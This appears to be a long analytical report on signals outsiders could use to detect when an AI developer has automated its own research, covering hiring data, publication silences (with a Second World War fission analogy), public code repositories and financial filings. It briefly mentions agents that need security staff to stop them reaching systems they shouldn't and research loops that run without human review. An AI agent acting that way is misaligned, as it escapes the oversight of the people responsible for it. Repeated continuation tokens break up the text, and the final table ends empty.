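Suppose a developer has 2,000 people in research and 10% of them leave each year. If it stops hiring completely, its research headcount falls by about 50 people, or 2.5%, in a quarter. If it stops hiring only junior research engineers, and they make up a fifth of the team, headcount falls by about 10 people, or 0.5%. Late updates to LinkedIn profiles could easily hide either change.

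The missing growth would be easier to see. At Anthropic's average rate, a team of 2,000 would grow to about 2,560 in a quarter, so a complete hiring freeze would leave it around 600 people short of its trend. In practice, the first quarter's shortfall would be smaller because people who had already accepted offers would still join.

Growth in other departments could also partly hide a slowdown in research hiring. If research accounts for 30% of staff and stops hiring while the other departments grow by 28%, total headcount still rises by about 20%. An observer would see a company still growing quickly, though somewhat more slowly than before.

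Job advertisements change sooner because a company can withdraw them on the day it changes its plans. They are also noisier. If a company normally posts 60 a month for research engineers, chance alone would typically move the number by about eight in either direction, so a month with 50 would mean very little. A fall to 30 for three months in a row would be unlikely to happen by chance, though it could still have an ordinary cause.

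### Researchers who stay but do less

Toner and colleagues warn that a company could sideline its researchers without dismissing them. The researchers' job titles and LinkedIn profiles would stay the same, even if AI agents were now choosing and running the experiments.

A company whose agents had taken over research would have good reasons to keep its human researchers. They could resume the work if the agents failed, and if dismissed, they might take their experience to competitors. The company could also afford to keep them. Anthropic's total staff costs were about a tenth of its revenue in the third quarter, and researchers account for only part of that. In a fast software-only loop, the important period could be over before the company had any financial reason to cut jobs.

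If a developer sidelined its researchers by automating their work, the most likely sign in hiring data would be fewer new job adverts, since a company has little reason to recruit more people for work that its current staff no longer do. The sidelined researchers would know what had happened, but employee disclosures are a separate source of evidence.

### Odd hiring

Automation might change the mix of jobs a company advertises before it changes the number. A company whose research depends on AI agents needs chips and electricity to run them, people to check their work, and security staff to stop the agents from accessing systems they shouldn't, but it needs fewer people to write experiment code. Chan and colleagues expect that human work could shift towards verifying that AI has designed and run experiments correctly.

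However, leading developers were already looking for most of these people. Four of the ten OpenAI adverts that FirstIn lists as open the longest are for power management, application security, alignment, and robustness and safety training. In August 2026, the power-management advert had been open for 1.8 years and the robustness advert for 3.2 years. Both predate the rise in agent use, so an observer who found them that month would have been wrong to read them as a response to automated research.

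Construction also explains many such jobs. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and a company spending on that scale needs specialists in chips and power whether people or AI do its research. A security incident, such as the one that led OpenAI to pause training in September 2026, can also prompt a company to hire more security staff.

A fall in research engineering jobs is therefore more informative than a rise in other jobs. It would be most convincing if adverts for research engineers dropped while the company kept raising its research spending and its other technical hiring did not fall. Adverts for people to supervise agents would add some support, but they would fit the expanding-pie model just as well as they would fit a move towards full automation.

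Pay could also change. Chan and colleagues suggest that a widening performance gap between researchers may mean that AI tools have become powerful enough to favour those who use them well, and they list salaries as one possible proxy for performance. However, outsiders mostly see averages and a few extreme cases. Kabir reports that Anthropic's average cost is $106,920 per employee per month, which doesn't show how widely pay varies. Competition between companies also raises pay for the best-known researchers, so a wider pay gap could have another cause.

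### Ordinary reasons to hire fewer people

Fast-growing companies often slow down. Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 during 2023, about 3.5-fold, while OpenAI grew from 375 to 770, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Anthropic's headcount then rose about threefold in 2024 and has grown at an average rate of about 2.7-fold a year since. A company may also hire fewer people to protect the quality of its recruits. Anthropic's 2026 prospectus describes talent density as more important than the amount of talent, according to DoNews.

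Companies can stop hiring abruptly for budget reasons. In March 2026, The Information reported that Microsoft had told managers in major divisions, including its Azure cloud business and North American sales, to suspend new hiring. Microsoft often slows hiring towards the end of its financial year, so the timing has a routine explanation.

OpenAI now has stronger financial reasons to cut costs. Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, and that it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) says the company reportedly wants employees to focus on short-term revenue. If OpenAI advertises fewer research jobs and more sales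 jobs this winter, these pressures would explain the change at least as well as automation.

A weak market for software jobs would have a similar effect, and it would make headcount even slower to react because employees with fewer offers elsewhere are less likely to leave. If departures fell from 10% to 5% a year, a complete hiring freeze would lower headcount by only a little over 1% in a quarter.

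An observer can partly correct for the market by comparing AI developers with other software companies. But those companies also use AI to write code, and Toner and colleagues expect that employment may change outside the AI industry too. If AI coding tools reduce junior hiring everywhere, a real change at an AI developer will look like part of a general slump. A developer may also hire fewer junior engineers because of coding tools that everyone can buy, without having automated its research any further.

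### Detection rate, false alarms and lag

The table gives guesses for three changes over six months, again for an observer who starts at 10%. The advert sign counts only if new adverts for research engineers fall by half for a full quarter while the company's other technical adverts hold steady.

| Version | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Estimate if the sign appears | Estimate if it doesn't |
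| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total headcount stops growing | 15% | 10% | 1.5 | 14% | 9% |
| Research-engineer adverts fall by half | 25% | 10% | 2.5 | 22% | 8% |
| More adverts for power, chips, security or oversight | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 12% | 8% |

The detection rate for headcount is low because a company can automate research while its other departments keep growing, and because sidelined researchers still count as employees. Job adverts have a higher detection rate, but a company might leave old ones up or keep hiring engineers for new tasks. The 10% false-alarm rate for adverts assumes the developer is financially healthy. At a company short of money, it could easily be 25%, which would reduce the likelihood ratio to 1.

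Job adverts can show a change within days, though an observer would need about three months of them to be reasonably confident. Official headcounts are usually slower, because listed American companies normally publish them only once a year. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) was quicker because it was for a share offering. It became public on October 26, 26 days after the date of the headcount, and iProUP's *Anthropic supera a Apple y Meta con u$s6,6 millones de ingresos* (2026) reported the revenue per employee the next day. If a developer stopped hiring researchers in January, its adverts could show the change by April, while the next official headcount might not appear until early the following year.

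## Research papers, code releases and technical disclosure

AI developers publish papers, code and reports on their models, and anyone can track what they publish. A developer that had automated its research might stop publishing the methods its agents discovered, to keep them from competitors. The best-known case of someone correctly inferring something from missing papers comes from the Second World War.

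### Flyorov and the missing fission papers

By April 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. Flyorov, who had helped discover spontaneous fission two years earlier, concluded that the Americans had a secret project and wrote to Stalin urging him to resume Soviet nuclear research. He was right about the project, according to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books.

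*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how physicists had imposed the silence on themselves. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, tried to organise it in early 1939 but failed when Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris insisted on publishing. In June 1940, with France falling to the German army, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within a few weeks his committee controlled all American publication on the subject. By then Szilard had persuaded colleagues to hold back two of the most important results, a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor and a paper predicting that reactors could make the element now called plutonium. German physicists got the carbon measurement wrong later that year and turned to heavy hydrogen, which they never had enough of.

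If Flyorov had drawn the same conclusion in the autumn of 1940, he would have been wrong. The American project was still tiny, according to Smyth's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. The first contract under the new defence research committee, signed that November, was for $40,000. A year later the total approved was about $300,000, while a single laboratory at MIT had a budget of several million. The government decided to enlarge the uranium work in December 1941, about eighteen months after the papers stopped. Until then, the silence was evidence that physicists feared a bomb was possible, but not that anyone was building one.

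There was also less research to publish. Smyth reports that so many physicists left for war work that Breit's committee eventually had almost no papers to consider. TIME reported during the war that *The Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little new research that wasn't secret. The item also mentioned that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship", so the policy itself was public.

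Soviet intelligence already had better evidence than Flyorov did. An agent in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to Carnegie Corporation (1995). That October, Moscow received the Maud report, in which a British scientific committee found that a bomb was feasible, according to *David Holloway’s Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). The Soviet government did not act on the report at first. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the material was a trap. Stalin ordered a project on September 28, 1942, after information about German work arrived by another route.

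It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw Flyorov's letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. The gap in the journals could have helped confirm the agents' reports, since it was independent of them.

### Why the same inference is harder for AI

The missing papers were good evidence because American physicists had been publishing fission results within weeks of finding them, and then stopped almost at once. They also had no commercial reason to keep quiet. In 1939 Joliot's group had a financial reason to publish, because it feared it would struggle to fund its work on nuclear power if others published first. Flyorov also knew the field well enough to recognise what was missing.

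AI companies publish much less about how they train their leading models, which is the subject that matters most here. OpenAI stopped disclosing the size, training data and training methods of its best models with GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic publishes a good deal on safety and automation, but it removed estimates of algorithmic progress from METR's assessment. Meta stayed open for longer, and in 2024 it described in detail how it had trained its Llama 3 models. If a company already publishes almost nothing on a subject, outsiders would not notice if it stopped.

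Google DeepMind had a long tradition of open research, but in April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that the company had introduced stricter vetting of its papers. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) recounts the report, and Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of it. "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing its papers on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, if it had written them now. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the company also held back work that showed its own models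 performing worse.

An embargo like this can produce a false alarm that closely resembles Flyorov's evidence. If a company that publishes strategic papers at a steady rate starts holding each one for six months, it publishes none for six months, then resumes at the old rate with older results. An observer who saw the gap but didn't know about the embargo might think the company had something new to hide, when it had only become more careful about competitors.

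Automation could also change the number of papers a company publishes, even if its publication policy stays the same. Human researchers want credit for their discoveries, which is why Szilard proposed paying young physicists to compensate them for not publishing. AI agents have no careers to advance, so their results may never become papers. But AI also makes papers much less work to write, so a company could easily publish more if it wanted to.

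### Changes in subject, and the lag from result to paper

The total number of papers is a poor measure, because a company can stop publishing on one subject and publish more on another. If a company that publishes 60 papers a quarter replaces its 15 on training methods with 15 more on safety, the total doesn't change. Even a large fall in sensitive papers could go unnoticed in a total like OpenAI's for October 2026, when the company released 722 mathematics papers in one day, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

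An observer has to sort papers by subject and check whether the number on training methods, model design and data falls while the number on other subjects holds steady. Sorting takes some judgement, since a safety paper may describe a training method in passing. When the numbers are small, a fall such as from 15 papers to 8 could be chance, and an observer needs a long record to test for that.

Papers also describe research that is months old. If writing takes three months and an embargo adds six, today's papers report results from nine months ago. A company that stopped writing up its methods today would keep publishing old ones until its backlog ran out. An observer would then need perhaps two quarters of low paper counts to be confident that the company had stopped, which makes fifteen months in all.

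The lag is much shorter if the company also blocks papers that are already in the queue. The fission physicists did this in 1940, when Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson to hold back a doctoral thesis already in proof. If a company suddenly withdrew finished papers or cancelled talks its researchers had agreed to give, that would resemble the physicists' behavior more than a slow decline in output would. Some of the researchers' co-authors at universities would probably know about it.

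### Reports on models and automation

Developers usually publish a model card or system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what risks they found. A missing or late report is weak evidence of anything other than haste. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, apparently violating promises made to the US government and at international summits, according to Nolan and Kahn's *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025). A simplified six-page card followed three weeks after release, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). The delay doesn't suggest that AI had taken over the company's research. These reports come out with a model or after it, so they reveal little about models that a company uses only internally.

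By 2026 the leading companies were disclosing more about automation than about training methods. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. AI was also at least a collaborator on more than 90% of Anthropic's research and development in August. But no leading company has published measurements of how well its staff understand what their agents produce. Such measurements would help show whether a company's researchers direct AI or merely approve its work.

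Employees sometimes disclose more than their companies do in official reports. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published a scale of AI adoption and placed Anthropic at step 3, "pushing toward 4". At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents, hundreds or thousands of them run at once, and people set the goals and handle exceptions. The post is better evidence of Anthropic's direction than any count of its papers, but it describes how the company writes software, not how it chooses research directions.

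Regular reports on automation could eventually give AI observers a record steady enough to make a sudden silence obvious, which Flyorov had and they mostly lack. Suppose a company published a quarterly figure for the share of its research led by AI, then stopped after two years as the share approached 100%. Competitors would learn little from one percentage, so commercial secrecy would be a less convincing excuse than it is for withholding training methods. The company might still have stopped because it feared regulation or had changed how it measured the share. For now the record is too short for this test, and companies can stop reporting at any time.

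### Results that reveal an unreleased model

Publications can also reveal a capability that outsiders didn't know a company had. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which proved that the equations describing the motion of fluids can break down in finite time, settling a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. According to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*, the proof was produced by an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

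The announcement also gave outsiders an idea of how many agents OpenAI could run. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's timeline. OpenAI heard rumours on September 1 that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. Within about a day it started agents on all the open ones, and it had the proof 88 hours after the launch. Kanchwala reports that about 10,000 agents worked in parallel, which would be 880,000 hours of work if they all ran the whole time. OpenAI could presumably put that many agents to work on AI research just as quickly.

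OpenAI's October 6 release showed that the same model could produce results in bulk. TechSpot reports that the 722 papers fall into 372 groups and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, the model solved roughly one in eleven. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An observer could therefore estimate what the internal model could do and how much computing it needed, while the model was still unavailable to the public.

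Outsiders can rarely measure the gap between a company's internal and released models, but these publications let them work out its minimum size at a known date. They also confirmed that OpenAI was using a stronger model than its customers had.

The September and October releases were much weaker evidence that AI had taken over OpenAI's research. A computer can check whether a proof is correct, but nobody can check a choice of research direction in the same way. In OpenAI's own account from the previous month, people still set the priorities. The releases were probably false alarms for an observer looking for full automation.

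A company also chooses which results to reveal. OpenAI could publish a theorem about fluids without helping its competitors build better models. If the same agents had halved the cost of training, the company would have had a strong reason to keep that secret. The timing of the September announcement depended partly on a rival effort. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on related problems for almost a year, and OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours. Without that competition, outsiders might have learned about the internal model later.

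### Public code repositories

Much AI software is open source, and its repositories record who proposed each change, who reviewed it and when. Bodkin and colleagues used these records to study how AI is changing the development of this software. They examined repositories from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers, and counted between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that others can comment on before it is merged into the project. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods found no sign of AI use, with the three quarters ending in June 2026.

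| Measure | First quarter of 2024 | By the second quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests with traceable AI use | None | 17% |
| Code submitted by regular contributors | Baseline | Median increase of 183% |
| Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines, AI used | Baseline for all pull requests | 36% of baseline |
| Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines, no AI detected | Baseline for all pull requests | 46% of baseline |
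| Reviewed share of pull requests from very high-volume accounts | About 50% | Below 30% |

The 17% is a minimum, because a programmer can use AI on a laptop and leave no trace in the repository. Bodkin and colleagues interpret the fall in comments as a sign that people are paying less attention to each line. But if reviewers wrote as many comments as before while the amount of code nearly tripled, the comment rate would fall to about 35% of its earlier level, which roughly matches the figures. Reviewers are probably paying about as much attention in total as before, but spreading it over much more code because of AI.

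The share of pull requests that receive any human review has changed less. It stayed at about 80% where the study detected no AI use. The share was about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests, but the difference disappeared when each contributor counted equally. The clearest decline was among 42 accounts that use automation to submit changes in bulk, with at least 300 merged in one quarter. Part of that decline came from changes in which repositories were active. In repositories active throughout, the share fell only to about 40%.

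These records are a poor guide to any one developer's private research. A company keeps its training code and experiments in private repositories, and it may have reasons to hide how much AI contributed to the code it does release. Leading companies report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, so the 17% figure also shows how much an outsider would miss. A rise in AI-written code is also ordinary now, because anyone can buy the same coding agents. Bodkin and colleagues cite an open-source project that already runs a fully automated research loop in which no human reviews the intermediate work.

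Public repositories are more useful when compared across developers. If one developer's public projects changed much faster than similar projects elsewhere, with accounts that submit changes in bulk making most of the changes and few people reviewing them, that developer would probably be relying on agents more than its competitors were. A developer could hide this by releasing less code, and that decline would be as hard to interpret as a fall in published papers.

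### Detection rate, false alarms and lag

The table gives guesses for four signs, again for an observer who starts at 10%. The period is six months, except for papers, where it is eighteen months because the fall takes so long to appear. The last row applies only to a company that has already published such figures for at least a year.

| Version | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Estimate if the sign appears | Estimate if it doesn't |
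| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers on training methods fall by half for two quarters | 30% | 25% | 1.2 | 12% | 9% |
| A publication reveals a much stronger internal model | 40% | 25% | 1.6 | 15% | 8% |
| AI-written code rises sharply in public repositories | 70% | 60% | 1.2 | 11% | 8% |
| Regular figures on automation stop | 25% | 10% | 2.5 | 22% | 8% |

Papers have a low detection rate because most leading developers already say little about their training methods. Their false-alarm rate is high because commercial caution has the same effect on publication as automation. A revealing publication is better evidence, but a company hiding its progress wouldn't publish one. The false-alarm rate in the last row assumes that the company has no strong legal or commercial reason to stop reporting.

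OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof three days after its agents found it, though the model must have improved earlier. Anyone can read a public repository on the day it changes, but a careful study takes longer. For example, Bodkin and colleagues' data end in June 2026, and their paper appeared in October. A fall in papers on training methods could take the full fifteen months to recognise, which is long enough for software efficiency to double six times even in Forethought's slow case.

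## Capital raises, chip orders and financial filings

Computing is a leading AI company's largest expense, and a company that sells shares to the public has to publish accounts. Outsiders can therefore track some developers' spending much more precisely than their research. It is harder to know whether spending would rise or fall if AI took over the research.

### Why spending could go either way

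A software-only loop needs no chip order, loan or share sale, so unremarkable finances are no evidence that people still do the research.

A developer whose research is speeding up has a good reason to buy more chips. Under Redwood Research's formula for combining labour and computing, if AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive, an extra chip adds about 66% more to the pace of algorithmic research than it did before. An extra chip's contribution falls back to its old level only when the developer has 2.5 times as many chips for experiments.

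A developer with fast-growing revenue would also buy more chips, whether or not it was automating its research. Efficiency gains alone don't determine whether chip spending rises or falls. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that computing is getting much cheaper as chips and software improve, but usage is growing faster still, so total spending keeps rising.

### What companies have to disclose, and how soon

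The table gives the main rules of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales and listed companies.

| Document | What it covers | Deadline | What the company can leave out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share prospectus (Form S-1) | Audited accounts, main risks, important contracts | Public at least 15 days before the company starts presenting the offer to investors | Earlier drafts until then; confidential contract terms that aren't material to investors |
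| Quarterly report (10-Q) | Unaudited accounts, changes in risks | 40 or 45 days after the quarter ends, depending on the type of company | How it divides computing between uses |
| Annual report (10-K) | Audited accounts, risks, headcount | 60 to 90 days after the year ends | The same |
| Notice of a major event (8-K) | Listed events, such as large new debts | Four business days | Most contracts made in the ordinary course of business |
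| Notice of a private share sale (Form D) | Amount raised, number of investors | 15 days after the first sale | Accounts and detailed plans for the money |

A prospectus has the most detail, but it can stay private for a long time. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft, and the public version followed 147 days later. A company also chooses what to include based on what matters to investors. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everyone else.

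Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) classes the company as a "non-accelerated filer", the category with the longest deadlines for regular reports. Its annual report for 2026 is therefore due by the end of March 2027 and its first quarterly report by mid-May. No accounting rule requires these reports to include the share of research that AI leads, which Anthropic published voluntarily in a separate post.

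A listed company must file a notice of a major event within days, but an AI developer could argue that buying computing is ordinary business and therefore exempt. The exemption doesn't cover a contract on which the business substantially depends, and a large new lease can require a separate notice. A listed developer would therefore probably have to file a notice of a chip lease worth tens of billions of dollars. It would never have to file one for moving chips it already had from people's experiments to agents' experiments.

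Much less information is available on private companies such as OpenAI. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, reports that OpenAI has also submitted a confidential prospectus. Until such a document becomes public, observers depend on announcements, court cases and leaks. When the Singaporean state fund GIC and others invested in Anthropic, the announcement said the money would go to safety research, computing to meet customers' demand, and products, which could describe almost any plan. Fortune (2026) reports that court documents revealed that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic. Epoch AI had to use press reports of Anthropic's own "optimistic" projections for the company's 2025 finances.

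Google DeepMind is hard to follow because its parent, Alphabet, doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other products, even though it publishes full accounts. Epoch AI's estimate of DeepMind's computing capacity at the end of 2025 therefore ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

### Suppliers' accounts

Most chip makers and cloud companies are publicly listed, so their accounts can give some information about customers that are not. Google Cloud's unfilled orders nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to more than $460 billion (24/7 Wall St., 2026). Anthropic has since disclosed commitments to Google's cloud worth about half of that increase, so it may have been one of the main causes. But someone reading Alphabet's accounts in the spring couldn't have known this. US accounting rules require a company to disclose the revenue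 from any customer that provides 10% or more of its total, but usually not the customer's name.

Shipment figures also don't show who will use the chips, or for what. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, and that their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of OpenAI's total computing power at the end of 2025.

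An observer would also have to combine many suppliers' accounts to follow one developer. Parekh lists the contracts in Anthropic's draft prospectus, which totalled as much as $750 billion. They included about $111 billion with Google's cloud, $110 billion with Amazon's and $31 billion with Microsoft's, up to $86 billion with the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda, and more than $160 billion for Broadcom's TPUs. The largest of these was just over a fifth of the total.

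### Anthropic's accounts in 2026

Anthropic's prospectus and its amendments are the best financial record of a developer that was automating its research. The table combines first-half totals with third-quarter figures from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

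| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 72% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating result | $1.7 billion loss | $1.0 billion profit | $0.6 billion loss |

Anthropic's compute spending rose by nearly two thirds in the second quarter of 2026 and by more than three quarters in the third. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts the company's 2023 spending at $433 million. Fourfold growth a year is about 41% a quarter, so spending in 2026 was growing much faster than the long-run trend. An observer who expected spending to grow faster because of the acceleration that METR measured would have seen that happen.

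Revenue explains most of that growth. It rose 2.4-fold between the first and second quarters, much faster than the compute bill, but in the third quarter the bill grew faster than revenue. If compute had stayed at 48% of revenue, it would have cost about $8.2 billion, $1.7 billion less than it did.

The $5 billion of short-term computing that Anthropic blames made up about half of the quarter's bill. If it cost a little over 50% more than computing under the company's multi-year contracts, that premium accounts for the whole $1.7 billion. A 25% premium would account for $1 billion and leave $0.7 billion unexplained.

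If two thirds of the third-quarter bill went to research, and AI-driven work used 12% of that, as it did in one week of July, AI-driven research cost about $0.8 billion. A change in the rental price of chips could have altered the bill by about the same amount, so a reader of the accounts couldn't have distinguished it from the entire cost of AI-driven research.

The operating result is even less useful. Anthropic's third-quarter loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations. Without that charge, the company would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

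Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI doesn't help much either. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year, according to You, and Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's spending has grown faster, but You and Bye (2026) show in *An update on AI's most important number* that its revenue has too. OpenAI's annualised revenue went from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, while Anthropic's went from $9 billion to a reported $65 billion in the first seven months of 2026. The difference in revenue is more than enough to explain the difference in spending, so Anthropic's faster spending growth is little evidence that it was further ahead in automating research.

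### A disclosure among the risk factors

The most direct evidence in Anthropic's filings was in the text. On November 2, the company added a warning that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 it told investors it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current ones. On November 9, in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that the model didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that this judgment and the statement to investors can both be true.

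An investor could look up the threshold's definition, which Anthropic had clarified in April after readers found the wording unclear. The statement also came in a legal document, where misleading investors can be costly, although the law limits what a company may say around a share offering.

However, the disclosure came about 13 months after the start of the acceleration that METR measured. It also concerned a threshold for the pace of progress, which a company can pass while people still direct most of the research, as they did at Anthropic. For someone trying to detect full automation, the statement was a false alarm, though much more informative than a rise in the compute bill. It also depended on Anthropic having a written threshold and selling shares that month, both of which were unusual.

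### What large commitments show

By November 10, Anthropic had disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is about 20% more than the $750 billion in the draft Parekh described three weeks earlier. The increase does not necessarily show sudden confidence about research, because the draft total included up to $150 billion of contracts still under negotiation and the two totals may not cover the same things.

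Much of the committed money is not due until after 2030, and only $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. If Anthropic's compute spending kept growing fourfold a year from its third-quarter level, it would spend about $100 billion in those 12 months. The commitments cover about 70% of that, so they don't show that Anthropic expected to need more computing over that period than its past growth would suggest. Anthropic may also add to these commitments.

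Anthropic's method for deciding how much to order also makes the total a poor guide to its research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring in. It may lose customers to competitors if it orders too little, or be unable to pay if it orders too much. Amodei said it therefore plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible. Orders based on such a pessimistic forecast would change only if the forecast did, and Anthropic's researchers could become much more hopeful about automation without affecting it.

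### Whether a shortage of money would hide the sign

A developer whose research had sped up might want many more chips but be unable to pay for them, so an observer watching for large orders would never see them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how likely this is. It uses the example of Anthropic, which announced $50 billion of US infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

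Other companies took on most of the debt for Anthropic's chips and data centres. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy racks of TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt. Broadcom agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stopped paying, but investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that protection. Project companies at five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of data-centre capacity, which they lease to Fluidstack, an operator that supplies Anthropic. Google provides support if Fluidstack can't pay its rent.

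Much of this financing was in place before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth at the leading developers.

That conclusion may not hold for every company. The arrangement relies on suppliers with strong finances, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a June projection that the combined capital spending of five of the largest suppliers, including Alphabet, would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI also reportedly had trouble raising money that autumn. If a developer is short of money, the absence of new orders is even weaker evidence.

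The $15.2 billion for buildings is the debt of project companies backed by publicly traded data-center developers such as TeraWulf and Hut 8. Observers therefore have to look in the developers' filings, which can include details of an expansion before the AI company that will use the buildings has published any accounts.

### Chips arrive more slowly than software improves

A large chip order takes months or years to fill. The lenders behind the $34.5 billion deal expect to release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. They expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. On October 26, 2026, Broadcom and a group of banks announced a second deal for Anthropic, a $63 billion chip lease with deliveries starting in 2027.

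If a developer had started a software-only loop on the day of that announcement, the loop would have reached its physical limits by mid-January in Forethought's fast case, with *r* at 3. Few if any of the new chips could have arrived by then. Even in the slow case, the existing chips would be doing over thirty times as much work before the last racks of an order like the first one arrived.

A chip order shows what a company expects to need, and it may have formed that expectation long before any change in its research. The order can't show how the company is using the chips it already has.

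Short-term rentals are better evidence of what a developer is doing now, because it pays extra to get the chips soon. A developer that suddenly accepted much higher prices might have found that each week of experiments had become more valuable, or it might equally be trying to avoid turning customers away. Anthropic's revenue was growing fast when it rented short-term computing, so customer demand is the simpler explanation in that case.

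### Whether investors know more

Lenders and large shareholders sometimes see information that the public doesn't. In April 2026, for instance, Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic, of which $30 billion depends on milestones. If any of those milestones are technical, a payment could show that Anthropic's research had reached one, but only to someone who knew the terms.

Interest rates give a more precise number, but they mainly measure how worried lenders are about default. Investors in the $34.5 billion deal required 8.5% on the debt without Broadcom's protection and 5.75% on most of the protected debt. The gap reflects both that protection and the order in which lenders are repaid. Automated research could reduce lenders' worry by improving Anthropic's products, or increase it by making new regulation more likely.

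Share prices react to news within minutes, but they depend mostly on expected revenue and profit margins. PitchBook calculates that Anthropic's private valuation of $965 billion required annual revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030 and gross margins of 40% to 50%. If margins were below 35%, PitchBook's estimate of fair value would fall by 70% to 81%. News about prices or computing costs could easily move a share price more than a rumour about research. Heavy spending can even put investors off. Axios reports that this happened to OpenAI in the spring, when demand for its shares weakened. Employees who know about a breakthrough can't legally trade on it, so the share price shouldn't reflect their knowledge until others find out.

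Anthropic's shares started trading nine days after it announced that it had met its threshold, so there is no daily price from before the announcement to compare with later ones. That comparison might have shown how investors respond to news of faster research.

### Detection rate, false alarms and lag

The table gives guesses for three signs over six months, again for an observer who starts at 10%. The second sign counts only if compute spending grows faster than revenue for two quarters in a row and changes in the price of computing don't explain the gap. The third applies only to companies that are publicly listed or preparing to list.

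| Version | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Estimate if the sign appears | Estimate if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
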